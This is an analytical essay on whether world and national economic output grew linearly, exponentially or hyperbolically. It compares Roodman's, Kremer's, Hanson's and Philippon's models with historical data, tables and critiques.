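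Interpolation also removes fluctuations. Roodman filled the gaps in his income series by assuming that income rises and falls with population. After the Black Death killed a large share of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, historians think the survivors' incomes rose because there was more land per person. In Roodman's series, average world income instead falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, and he names this as a weakness of his method.

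The number of data points can also mislead. If two estimates a thousand years apart are interpolated to give a value for every century, the series has eleven points but only two pieces of information. A statistical test that treats all eleven as observations will greatly overstate the certainty of its results, and will show an excellent fit for whichever curve the interpolation used. For this reason, Roodman left out HYDE's population figures, which mainly interpolate older estimates at regular intervals. He thinks such interpolation may help climate modellers but can harm a study of population growth itself.

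Our World in Data's chart *GDP growth over the very long run* combines three sources that use different prices. It starts from World Bank data for 1990 onwards, extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, and uses Maddison's older growth rates for the years before that. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) examines how the choice of base year for comparing prices between countries biases estimates of past incomes.

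### What GDP leaves out

Even a perfect record of GDP would miss much of what people gained. The standard example is artificial light. A conventional price index follows the prices of candles, lamp oil, electricity and other things people buy for lighting. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus instead estimated the price of the light itself, going back to Babylonian times. He found that conventional indexes had understated the growth in the output of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or between 3.5 and 4 percentage points a year.

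We can infer little from the lighting result about the size of the gap for bread or haircuts. But entirely new goods raise the same problem. De Long writes that he would be extremely unhappy if he could keep his income but buy only what people already made before 1800. Maddison's method would count this as no loss. De Long estimates that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. With this adjustment, estimated world output grew by about 2.8% a year from 1800 to 2000, compared with about 2.1% without it.

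Roodman rejects the adjustment because goods also improved and became more varied before 1800, and nobody has measured by how much. A correction that starts in 1800 changes the shape of the curve, because it makes estimated growth speed up at that date. If GDP instead missed one percentage point of growth in every year of history, the correction would turn exponential growth at 2% into exponential growth at 3% and leave the shape unchanged.

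GDP also misses most work that nobody pays for. According to the economist Paul Ormerod, Nordhaus and James Tobin proposed a broader measure in 1972 that added the value of leisure and unpaid work. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* argues that people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money. An ancient GDP figure is therefore an estimate of what things would have been worth if people had sold them.

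GDP also does not measure what a society is able to do, which is what Chollet's claim is about. Roodman chose output over population because he thinks it is a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. That seems reasonable for the modern period. But in Maddison's figures, output per person was only 21% higher in 1500 than in 1 CE, even though people by then had the printing press, the mechanical clock and ocean-going ships. Under Malthusian conditions, much of the benefit of better techniques went into feeding more people, so total output reflects that benefit better than output per person does. But total output also grows when farmers clear new land and work it with the same techniques as before.

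## World output over twelve thousand years: accelerating growth or a series of exponentials

In Roodman's series, world output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. On average, it doubled every 1,335 years before 1820 and every 30 years after that. The most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The growth rates and doubling times in the table are calculated from his figures.

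| Period | Output at the start | Output at the end | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion | 0.005% | 14,900 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | $2.0 billion | $22 billion | 0.06% | 1,160 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | $22 billion | $78 billion | 0.13% | 550 years |
| 1–1000 | $78 billion | $120 billion | 0.04% | 1,630 years |
| 1000–1500 | $120 billion | $274 billion | 0.17% | 420 years |
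| 1500–1700 | $274 billion | $397 billion | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | $397 billion | $741 billion | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | $741 billion | $1.1 trillion | 0.8% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | $1.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | $2.8 trillion | $5.3 trillion | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1970 | $5.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 1970–2000 | $13.8 trillion | $36.8 trillion | 3.3% | 21 years |
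| 2000–2019 | $36.8 trillion | $73.6 trillion | 3.7% | 19 years |

No single exponential comes close to fitting this record. One that passes through the first and last figures doubles every 776 years, which puts output at $12 trillion in 1 CE and $62 trillion in 1820. Those values are about 155 and 83 times Roodman's estimates, and even the large errors in the early data cannot explain such gaps. A straight line fits even worse. A logistic curve also fails, because its growth rate is highest at the start, whereas the growth rate of world output has risen several hundredfold.

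The acceleration was uneven, though. Output grew more slowly in the first millennium CE than in the thousand years before it, and more slowly after 1970 than in the two decades before. Some researchers treat the whole record as one accelerating process with random ups and downs, while others see a few long eras, each with its own constant growth rate.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers an explanation for the acceleration that combines two older ideas. One is that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The other is Malthus's idea that better techniques lead to more people rather than richer people. Together they form a loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise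 output, and more output feeds more people.

Kremer's simplest model works as follows:

- Output depends on technology A, population N and a fixed amount of land: Y = A·N^α, where α is less than 1.
- Income per person is A·N^(α−1), which falls as people crowd onto the land. The population grows until income is back at subsistence, so N settles at a level proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
- Technology grows at the rate g·N, where g is the research productivity of one person.
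- Population therefore grows at the rate g·N/(1−α), which is proportional to N.

Land's share of output is 1−α. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of it, since landlords usually take less than half of a sharecropper's harvest. At one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so the feedback exponent p is 2 and growth is hyperbolic in the strict sense.

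His population figures roughly match this. The population was about 4 million in 10,000 BCE and grew by 0.0045% a year after that. By the 1960s it was 3 billion and growing by 2% a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The match is much looser over shorter periods, and growth stopped or reversed around the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War. Since the 1960s the growth rate has fallen while the population kept rising, which the simple model cannot reproduce.

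The third step of the model assumes that each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Kremer also considered a more pessimistic case, in which each invention adds the same absolute amount. Technology would then grow linearly if population were constant. But if population responds to technology, population's growth rate still rises, in proportion to N^(2/3) instead of N, so p is about 1.67. With land's share at one-third, his formula gives exponential growth only if each doubling of technology cuts the amount one person can add to it by three-quarters. So even if Chollet were right that a fixed number of researchers makes linear progress, a system that uses the results to support more researchers could still accelerate.

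Ideas cross borders, so the loop does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people. A proper test therefore needs societies that had no contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World for thousands of years. Kremer found that, among societies without technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his conclusion that they also reached higher levels of technology and denser populations.

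This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the world data, in which population rose along with almost everything else. But there are only a few such land masses, and they differed in more than population. Roodman cites Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's north–south orientation created ecological barriers to the spread of innovations, and that these barriers long isolated sub-Saharan Africa from Eurasia. If Diamond is right, geography can make one region grow more slowly than another with the same population.

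### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman extends the loop from people to everything an economy uses. Suppose that one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output, and that reinvestment doubles all four within a generation. Doubling the first three doubles output, because it is like adding a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to four units. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input gains four units instead of one. That triples each input, from 2 to 6, and multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth accelerates because everyone can use the same technology at once. The example assumes that improving technology by one unit always takes the same investment.

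For the data, Roodman reduces all this to a single equation for output Y:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The s term is growth from reinvestment, and the δ term is growth or decay at a constant percentage rate. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a random step at each instant and σ sets the size of the steps. Without the shocks and the δ term, the equation reduces to dx/dt = s·x^p with p = 1 + B. Roodman calls B the scale effect. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and accelerates if B is positive.

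Roodman includes the shocks in his equation because growth depends on the level of output. A plague that lowers output also lowers growth afterwards, so its effects build up over centuries. Kremer's statistical method added a separate error to each period, so it missed this build-up. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories, his estimates of B were typically off by about 0.05, and those from Kremer's method by almost three times as much. This shows that Roodman's method is more precise if history follows his equation, but it doesn't show that history follows it.

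To fit the model, he calculated how probable each recorded output was, given the one before it, and chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole series most probable. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. His preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one figure per decade after 1950, because annual figures include business cycles that could bias B downwards.

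In that version B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 47%. Roodman also tested whether exponential growth with random shocks could explain the data equally well. His test statistic was 61.7, and anything above about 3.8 rejects exponential growth at the usual 5% level. He rejected it in all four versions of the series he tried.

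Since p is above 1, world output in the model eventually becomes infinite, and it does so by 2047 in half of the simulated futures. The table shows how that date and B change with the data.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Starting in 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Starting in 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
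| Early output lower (by 63% in 10,000 BCE) | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early output higher (2.7 times as much in 10,000 BCE) | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred version, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, 10,000 BCE–2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B is well above zero in every row, so the finding of acceleration does not depend on one choice of data. B's exact size is less certain. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses De Long's figures without his adjustment for new goods, finds that growth rates rise roughly linearly with the size of the economy, which would mean a B of about 1. Roodman's tests for errors in the early data are also limited, because they move all the old figures in the same direction. An error at only one date, such as an estimate for 1 CE that is too low, would be more serious.

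The last two rows of the table give reason to doubt the predicted date. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median predicted date for an economic explosion was 2022, but none occurred that year. Adding nineteen years of data to Roodman's own series moved the median from 2031 to 2047.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either, because real innovations take time to spread. In another simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, and output took off as before and then crashed almost to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could grow or shrink sharply.

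### Where the hyperbola misses

Roodman also checked the model against history by fitting it only to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations that started from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the growth up to the previous date. Since 1990, four figures in a row have been low in the simulated range. If the model were correct, its errors would go in both directions in no particular order. These runs suggest that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than that pattern implies.

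At 2019's level of output, the fitted equation predicts growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Output rose more than fivefold between 1970 and 2019, which according to the equation should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5. Instead, growth was lower after 2000 than in the 1950s and 1960s.

The model also overstates how likely such misses are. To keep the mathematics solvable, Roodman tied the size of the random shocks to the same exponent that governs acceleration, and he warns that this may misstate how random economic history has been. With his preferred values, a typical one-year random swing in 2019 would be about 10% of world output. In his series, output has fallen in only one year since 1950, by less than 1% in 2009. With more realistic shocks, the slow growth of recent decades would look far less likely under the model.

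The equation does even worse with output per person, which is closer to what Chollet had in mind. Roodman fitted it to world output per person and to output per person in France, which he used to represent the most advanced economies. In both cases the typical simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BCE. These series stay flat for thousands of years and then rise within a few centuries, and an equation with a single variable cannot easily reproduce both patterns. The good fit to total output therefore depends heavily on population, which accounts for most of the growth before modern times.

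### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson instead describes world output as a sum of several exponentials, each with its own constant doubling time, so growth does not accelerate within an era. The faster ones begin so small that for a long time they hardly affect the total. For example, a new sector that starts as a thousandth of an almost stagnant economy and doubles every 15 years will be about as large as the rest of the economy after 150 years. Total growth will have risen sharply, although neither part's growth rate has changed.

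Hanson fitted two versions of the series-of-exponentials model to his modified form of De Long's output series. One adds the exponentials. The other combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a controls how suddenly the new mode takes over. When a = 1, this is the plain sum. When a is large, the economy switches almost at once, and when a is near zero, it changes very gradually. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

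| Growth mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, adjustable transitions | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The plain sum needs a fourth term that corresponds to no obvious way of making a living. Hanson suspects that this term only smooths the slow change from farming to industry, and he prefers the version with adjustable transitions, which does without it. His estimate of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which was sudden, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which was gradual. He argues that farming took over suddenly because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. He attributes the slower transition to industry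 to better farming, which freed workers for industry, and to farmers' ability to use industrial technology.

The average error is 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the adjustable version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favours Hanson's curves too much, because each has eight adjustable numbers while a hyperbola has two or three, and extra numbers always improve the fit to known data. He also used a smooth hyperbola rather than one with random shocks like Roodman's. A hyperbola with shocks would not have to pass close to every point.

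A sum of exponentials is also hard to take literally. If the industrial mode had always doubled every 15 years, it would have been worth far less than a trillionth of a cent two thousand years before it became the largest part of the economy. More plausibly, industry started at some point and then grew at a steady rate. Hanson does offer some evidence for fast growth inside a slow economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

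Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. In the preferred version, each new mode doubled output roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, and Hanson thought this might happen within a century. He estimated the size of the speed-up from only three earlier transitions, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. The preferred version also implied that growth would keep speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson put the actual doubling time at about 15 years when he wrote, and the next doubling in Roodman's series took 19. Recent growth therefore does not fit either model well, though it fits the plain sum, with its steady industrial mode, fairly well.

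### Doubts about a single law of growth

Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the evidence for hyperbolic growth is weaker than its supporters think. In the discussion below the essay, he said that economic history looks so complicated and varied that he would be surprised if one variable, some noise and a few constant parameters could describe it well. He also thought that Kremer's regressions showed only that population growth had increased, which everyone already knew and which is also true of many non-hyperbolic curves. He considered Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative, but he also described one in which growth slowed during each era until a breakthrough started the next. In the non-hyperbolic account he found most likely, growth within each era followed no simple pattern but could not exceed a rough upper limit, which rose from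 one era to the next.

Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output (B = 1). A B of 0.55 fails that test but still produces accelerating growth, with output becoming infinite at a finite date. He also defended Kremer, who had checked whether his regression's errors were independent, as they should be if the model is right. But Roodman accepted the main alternative, that growth may well accelerate in episodes, because his own model could not explain the industrial revolution as ordinary noise. He thought it possible that all of those episodes are in the past.

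Another commenter defended the smoother account. He saw a convincing reason for a jump when farming replaced hunting, because the food people grow can quickly overtake the food they find. For the last ten thousand years, he saw many possible reasons for a jump but no single convincing one. He still agreed with Garfinkel that the data are too poor to show whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems about right for the period before 1500.

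Tom Davidson raised different objections after studying Roodman's model in detail. He then wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* for Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Roodman also worked. In the report, Davidson accepts that growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years, but notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

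One of Davidson's objections is that the model begins its forecast in 2020 with growth of about 7% a year, because it infers growth from the level of output and ignores the latest growth rate. The forecast therefore skips much of the acceleration towards explosive growth, including the slowest part. In the original model, the median date for growth reaching 30% a year was 2043. When Davidson lowered the starting rate to 3.5%, close to the recent world average, the median moved to about 2075. With a rate of 2%, closer to growth in the richest countries, it moved to 2110 or later. He did not claim that the adjusted models were better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow, but they show how much the early date depends on a starting rate well above actual growth.

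Davidson also objects to the causal assumption in Roodman's theory that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson prefers models in which ideas come from researchers and get harder to find, such as the one in Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999). Jones set out to explain why living standards barely rose for thousands of years and then rose dramatically in less than two centuries. In the version of his research equation that Kremer discusses, technology eventually grows at the rate n/(1−φ), where n is population growth and φ measures how much existing technology helps research. With φ = 0.5, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year. Technological growth speeds up for as long as population growth does, and technology grows exponentially when population growth is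 steady.

This looks like the best available explanation because the same mechanism accounts for both the long acceleration and the steadier growth since then. Growth is hyperbolic while higher output increases the number of people having ideas, and stops being hyperbolic when that link breaks. If so, the exponent Roodman estimated would describe an economy that no longer exists in that form, and his equation could not be used to predict when a similar feedback might return.

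### What evidence could decide between them

The two models differ most over the farming era. Hanson's model implies a doubling time of about 900 years from before 4000 BCE until the eighteenth century. Roodman's equation, without its random shocks, implies a doubling time that shrinks from about 3,000 years in 4000 BCE to 430 in 1 CE and 215 in 1500.

In Roodman's series, output doubled about every thousand years from 4000 to 1000 BCE, which looks like Hanson's steady farming mode. From 1000 to 1500 CE the doubling time was 420 years, which is closer to the hyperbola. But in the first millennium CE it was 1,630 years, far longer than either model implies. The apparent steadiness of the early period may also be weak evidence, because the population figures behind it (7, 14, 27 and 50 million) are so close to exact doublings that they could easily reflect a rule of thumb.

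To show whether the growth rate rose gradually or stayed constant during the farming era, researchers would need data for enough dates within it, from sources other than the widely copied population atlas, such as excavated settlements. Separate series for different regions would help even more, because regions with little contact provide independent evidence about the same process. Roodman considered using regional series but gave up because Eurasia dominates the world total, so its series adds little, and the atlas has figures for the Americas for only seven dates up to and including 1500. Radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel collected suggest that farming accelerated growth separately in several regions. This favours growth in episodes, but a global average of many small jumps at different times could still look smooth.

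A fair comparison would also need a version of Hanson's model with explicit random shocks. Roodman says he knows of no simple equation that produces growth in episodes, so nobody can yet calculate how probable the historical record is under each model while allowing for the extra parameters. The comparison should include what each model would have predicted in advance. Roodman's equation, fitted to data up to 1700, implied about a 5% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. An exponential fitted to the farming era would not have predicted the industrial revolution, because the new growth mode was still too small to be visible in total output.

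Future growth could settle part of the question sooner than archaeology. If growth stays near 3% while output doubles again, the hyperbola will fit the data even worse than it does now. A sudden jump to a much shorter doubling time would suit Hanson's account better, although Roodman's model could also accommodate a jump because it allows for large random swings. A gradual rise in growth as output rises would favour the hyperbola.

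### Yudkowsky's "almost any timescale"

Yudkowsky was right that world output over the full twelve thousand years contradicts Chollet. Yearly gains in output have grown enormously, which rules out linear growth, and the growth rate rose for most of that time, which no simple S-curve allows. Roodman's and Hanson's models are both consistent with this, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which model is better.

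But Chollet was wrong if he meant that the long-run graph shows exponential growth, because the doubling time fell from thousands of years to about twenty. If the world economy counts as a self-improving system, it has grown faster than exponentially, although Chollet considered even exponential growth impossible in practice. Extrapolating the long-run curve as an exponential also gives a misleading forecast, because the average doubling time over the whole period is 776 years and the latest one is 19.

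"Almost any timescale" is also too strong. Between 1 and 1000 CE, world output rose by only about half. At the midpoint, a straight line between the two estimates gives $99 billion and an exponential gives $97 billion. The difference is about 2%, and nobody knows ancient output that precisely. We therefore can't tell from these estimates whether growth in that millennium was linear or exponential, and the same is true of any period in which output grew so little.

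The long record does not rule out a future ceiling, because hyperbolic growth with a distant limit would have looked the same so far. But the totals show no sign of a limit yet. Yearly gains on a logistic curve shrink once the level passes half of the ceiling, whereas the world economy's average yearly gain rose from about $0.8 trillion between 1970 and 2000 to $1.9 trillion between 2000 and 2019.

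## World and national output since 1820: constant rates or constant increments

The best evidence for exponential growth comes from the United States. Roodman notes that output per person there has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. At that rate it doubles every 41 years and rises about 29-fold between 1820 and 2019. Linear growth between the same two levels would have added about 14% of the 1820 level every year, so the growth rate would have fallen from 14% in 1821 to 0.5% in 2019. American growth did not slow in this way, which rules out linear growth over the two centuries as a whole.

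Over shorter periods, an average growth rate can hide a gradual change in the rate. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) fitted an exponential curve and a quadratic curve to US output per person from 1890 to 2019. In the quadratic, yearly gains rise by a fixed amount each year. Both curves fit well by eye, but the quadratic fits slightly better. By the end of the period, the exponential misses actual output by about $8,000 per person, or 13%. This gap looks small on the logarithmic scale that textbooks use.

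### Why a constant rate is hard to explain

Most growth models produce a constant growth rate because economists assume one. In Robert Solow's model of 1956, people save part of their income and invest it in machines. Each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before, while existing machines keep wearing out. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and output per worker stops growing unless technology improves. If technology improves by a constant percentage each year, output per worker eventually grows at a constant rate too, but the model does not explain why technology would improve that way.

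Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016) reviewed the main theories of growth in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* and found that most of them hold one or more ratios constant, such as the share of income that people save. One later model avoids Solow's slowdown by counting skills as capital and assuming that output is proportional to capital. If output is 0.35 times capital, people save 20% of it and 5% of capital wears out each year, then capital and output both grow by 2% a year forever. The growth rate stays constant only if output rises exactly in proportion to capital, which is the knife-edge case of p = 1 again.

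Standard growth models let some inputs respond to output while others grow at a rate set outside the model. Roodman let every input respond to output and found that steady positive growth essentially never occurs. Charles Jones argued in 2003 that population growth is the most plausible ultimate source of constant exponential growth because it is rooted in biology, and Roodman considers this explanation sensible. Yet US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in output per person did not fall with it.

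That objection is weaker than it looks, because the United States, like Kremer's Belgium, uses ideas from abroad. Still, nobody has a simple theory of why the rate stayed near 1.7% for two centuries. Roodman therefore leaves open whether the steadiness is a temporary departure from accelerating growth or a transition to slower-than-exponential growth.

### Testing rich countries one by one

Lange and his co-authors tested for such a slowdown in real GDP per person in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. The sample covered western and southern Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They left out Germany because of reunification.

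They first fitted a straight line and an exponential to each country's series, and the line fitted better in 12 of the 18. But this comparison can mislead. Their statistical tests gave little reason to think that output returns to a fixed trend after a recession. If it does not, one bad year lowers every later figure, and the errors around a fitted curve are no longer independent. So in their main test they modelled the change from one year to the next:

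change in year t = b·(1 + r)^(t−1) + random error

Here b is the first year's gain and r is the rate at which the gains grow. Linear growth means r = 0. In an economy growing exponentially at 2%, the gains also grow by 2% a year, so r is 2%. Values in between describe growth that is faster than linear and slower than exponential. The researchers tried 50 values of r from 0 to 6% and kept the one that scored best on a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

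| Years | Countries where r = 0 fits best | r for the United States | r for the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–2013 | 11 of 18 | 0% | 0.25% |
| 1970–2013 | 13 of 18 | 0% | 0% |
| 1960–2007 | 4 of 18 | 0.7% | 3.2% |

The result depends heavily on the last six years. The United Kingdom's growth looks exponential in data up to 2007, but nearly linear when the data run to 2013 and include the financial crisis and its aftermath. Both end dates skew the result, because 2007 was the top of a boom and 2013 fell during a weak recovery. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this and say they found no clear evidence that growth in rich countries is generally linear or generally exponential.

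The US result holds up better when the dates change. Even in the period ending in 2007, yearly gains in US output per person grew by only 0.7% a year, well below the 1.7% that exponential growth at the long-run rate would require. Two 2006 studies cited by Lange and his co-authors also found linear growth in most of the countries they examined, though with weaker statistical methods. *Real GDP per capita* (2021) goes further and proposes that the normal trend in developed countries is a fixed yearly increment, and it attributes deviations to changes in the number of people of a particular age.

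### Philippon's additive growth

Philippon looked for linear growth in productivity instead of output. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The usual formula is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and A is TFP. Philippon's main data source sets α at 0.3. If a country has the same machines and works the same hours as last year but produces 1% more, its TFP has risen by 1%. Nobody measures A directly. Economists calculate it from the other three quantities, so it includes better technology along with better management, better education and any errors in the data. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes it as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive.

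With US TFP set at 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 a year until 2019. That was 2.45% growth at first. After about 40 years TFP had doubled, so the same increment was half the percentage, and after 60 years growth was down to 1%. In Philippon's account, this slowdown in American productivity growth, which has long puzzled economists, needs no explanation because the increments did not shrink.

He tested the idea by forecasting. A line and an exponential fit TFP from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, but when he extended both to 2019, the line stayed close to actual TFP while the exponential ended far above it. He then repeated the test with data since 1890, re-estimating the trend each year and forecasting ten years ahead. The typical error for the United States was 8.6% of average TFP with constant increments and 10.7% with a constant rate. For forecasts twenty years ahead, the errors were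 14.5% and 20.9%. Constant increments also gave better ten-year forecasts in all 23 countries for which he had long series.

Philippon found one break in the American series, around 1933, when the yearly increment more than tripled. He connects it with the spread of electric power and the internal combustion engine. For earlier centuries he used British output per person as a rough guide to TFP and found breaks around 1650 and 1830. The new increment was larger at each break as a share of TFP at the time, rising from 0.35% in 1650 to 0.82% in 1830 and 3.3% in the 1930s. So TFP in Philippon's model grows linearly within an era and accelerates from one era to the next, much like growth in Hanson's sequence of modes.

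These results are the best quantitative support for Chollet's observation about linear progress. TFP is closer than GDP to what he meant by progress because it excludes growth in resources, and in the United States it appears to have risen almost linearly for about 90 years.

But when TFP grows linearly, output per person grows faster than linearly. Higher TFP makes machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them, and output per hour eventually rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.3, a rise in TFP from 1 to 2 multiplies output per hour by 2.7, and a further rise to 3 brings it to 4.8 times its original level, a larger gain than the first. Output per hour then grows with a feedback exponent p equal to α, or 0.3, so its percentage growth rate falls but output never levels off.

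Whether technology grows linearly also depends on how the formula is written. An economist could equally assume that technology multiplies only labour. Its level is then A^(1/(1−α)), which curves upwards if A is linear. When Philippon subtracted the effect of better schooling from US TFP, the increments shrank slightly over time, but not by a statistically significant amount. When he also let technology multiply only labour, the increments were constant again, and he saw no clear statistical reason to prefer one of the two linear versions. He warns that future growth could be slower if the educational gains of the twentieth century cannot be repeated.

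Philippon also argues that exponential growth has implausible consequences. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, output per hour today would be about twice as high under exponential growth, because every later invention would build on the higher level. With constant increments, GDP would be about 15% higher. Few people would believe the first figure, but this appeal to intuition is much weaker evidence than the forecasts.

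### What critics answered

*report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized Philippon for not calculating how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. Using US TFP since 1954, the post found that linear growth made the data about 50 times as probable as exponential growth did. Most of this advantage came from the fact that percentage swings in TFP have become smaller since the 1950s, not from the trend. The linear model predicts smaller swings because its random shocks have a constant absolute size, so they become a smaller share of TFP as it grows. When the size of the shocks was allowed to change over time in both models, the ratio fell from about 50 to 1.56. Someone who had considered both models equally likely would then give the linear one a probability of only 61%.

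The critic also gave an exponential model the same three breaks that Philippon had used for Britain. It fitted the long British series better than the linear model by a calculated factor of 3,742, though the critic suspected that a programming mistake or a poor search for the best fit had inflated that number. A commenter asked why one must choose between a line and an exponential when there are many curves in between.

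*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) supplies the missing probabilities. Its first author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Charles Jones mentioned above. The paper compares ten-year forecasts because linear and exponential growth barely differ from one year to the next. If growth starts at 2% a year and random noise is about 1%, the two forecasts take about ten years to separate clearly. The paper starts with a 10% probability for constant increments and updates it with US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–1946. The probability stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s.

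Their main exponential model still assumes percentage shocks of constant size, so the criticism about volatility partly applies to it too. But they also compared the squared errors of the forecasts, ignoring the uncertainty in each model's forecasts, and constant increments again gave smaller errors. Shrinking volatility is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Jones and colleagues also found support for constant increments outside the United States. Constant increments did better in most of the 23 countries. Ireland was the notable exception, because multinational companies distort its GDP. TFP grew nearly linearly in Korea and Taiwan, even during their "miracle growth". China was ambiguous, since its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then rose strongly, with some acceleration between 2000 and 2010. Jones and colleagues are slightly more cautious in the National Bureau of Economic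 Research version. In its abstract, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and call growth there "conditionally additive".

They also concede that they could not reject models in which TFP curves upwards only weakly. It seems right to conclude from the whole exchange that American productivity has grown more slowly than exponentially since the Second World War, but that the evidence for exactly linear growth is much weaker.

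### World growth and catching up

Total world output has followed a different pattern from output in the richest economies. The per-person figures in the table are Roodman's output figures divided by world populations of 2.5 billion in 1950, 3.7 billion in 1970, 6.1 billion in 2000 and 7.7 billion in 2019.

| Period | Growth of output per year | Growth of population per year | Growth per person per year | Average yearly gain per person (1990 dollars) |
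|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% | $80 |
| 1970–2000 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% | $77 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% | $186 |

Output per person grew by almost the same average amount per year in both periods between 1950 and 2000, which is consistent with linear growth. After 2000 the average annual gain more than doubled, which is not. Total output slowed less than population did over these seven decades, and Roodman attributes much of this to historically poor countries such as China catching up with richer ones.

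A country that is catching up can adopt machines and methods that others have developed, so it can grow much faster than a country that has to invent them. The International Monetary Fund estimates that advanced economies grew by roughly 2% a year between 2000 and 2019, while emerging and developing economies grew by more than 5%. The world rate of 3.7% therefore averages catch-up growth with growth that depends on new inventions.

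As in Hanson's sum of exponentials, such an average can rise even if neither group speeds up. Suppose two groups of countries start with equal output and grow by 2% and 5.5% a year. Their combined output grows by 3.75% at first. After 19 years, the faster group produces almost two-thirds of the total, and the combined rate is 4.3%. A constant world rate would therefore require growth to slow in at least one of the groups.

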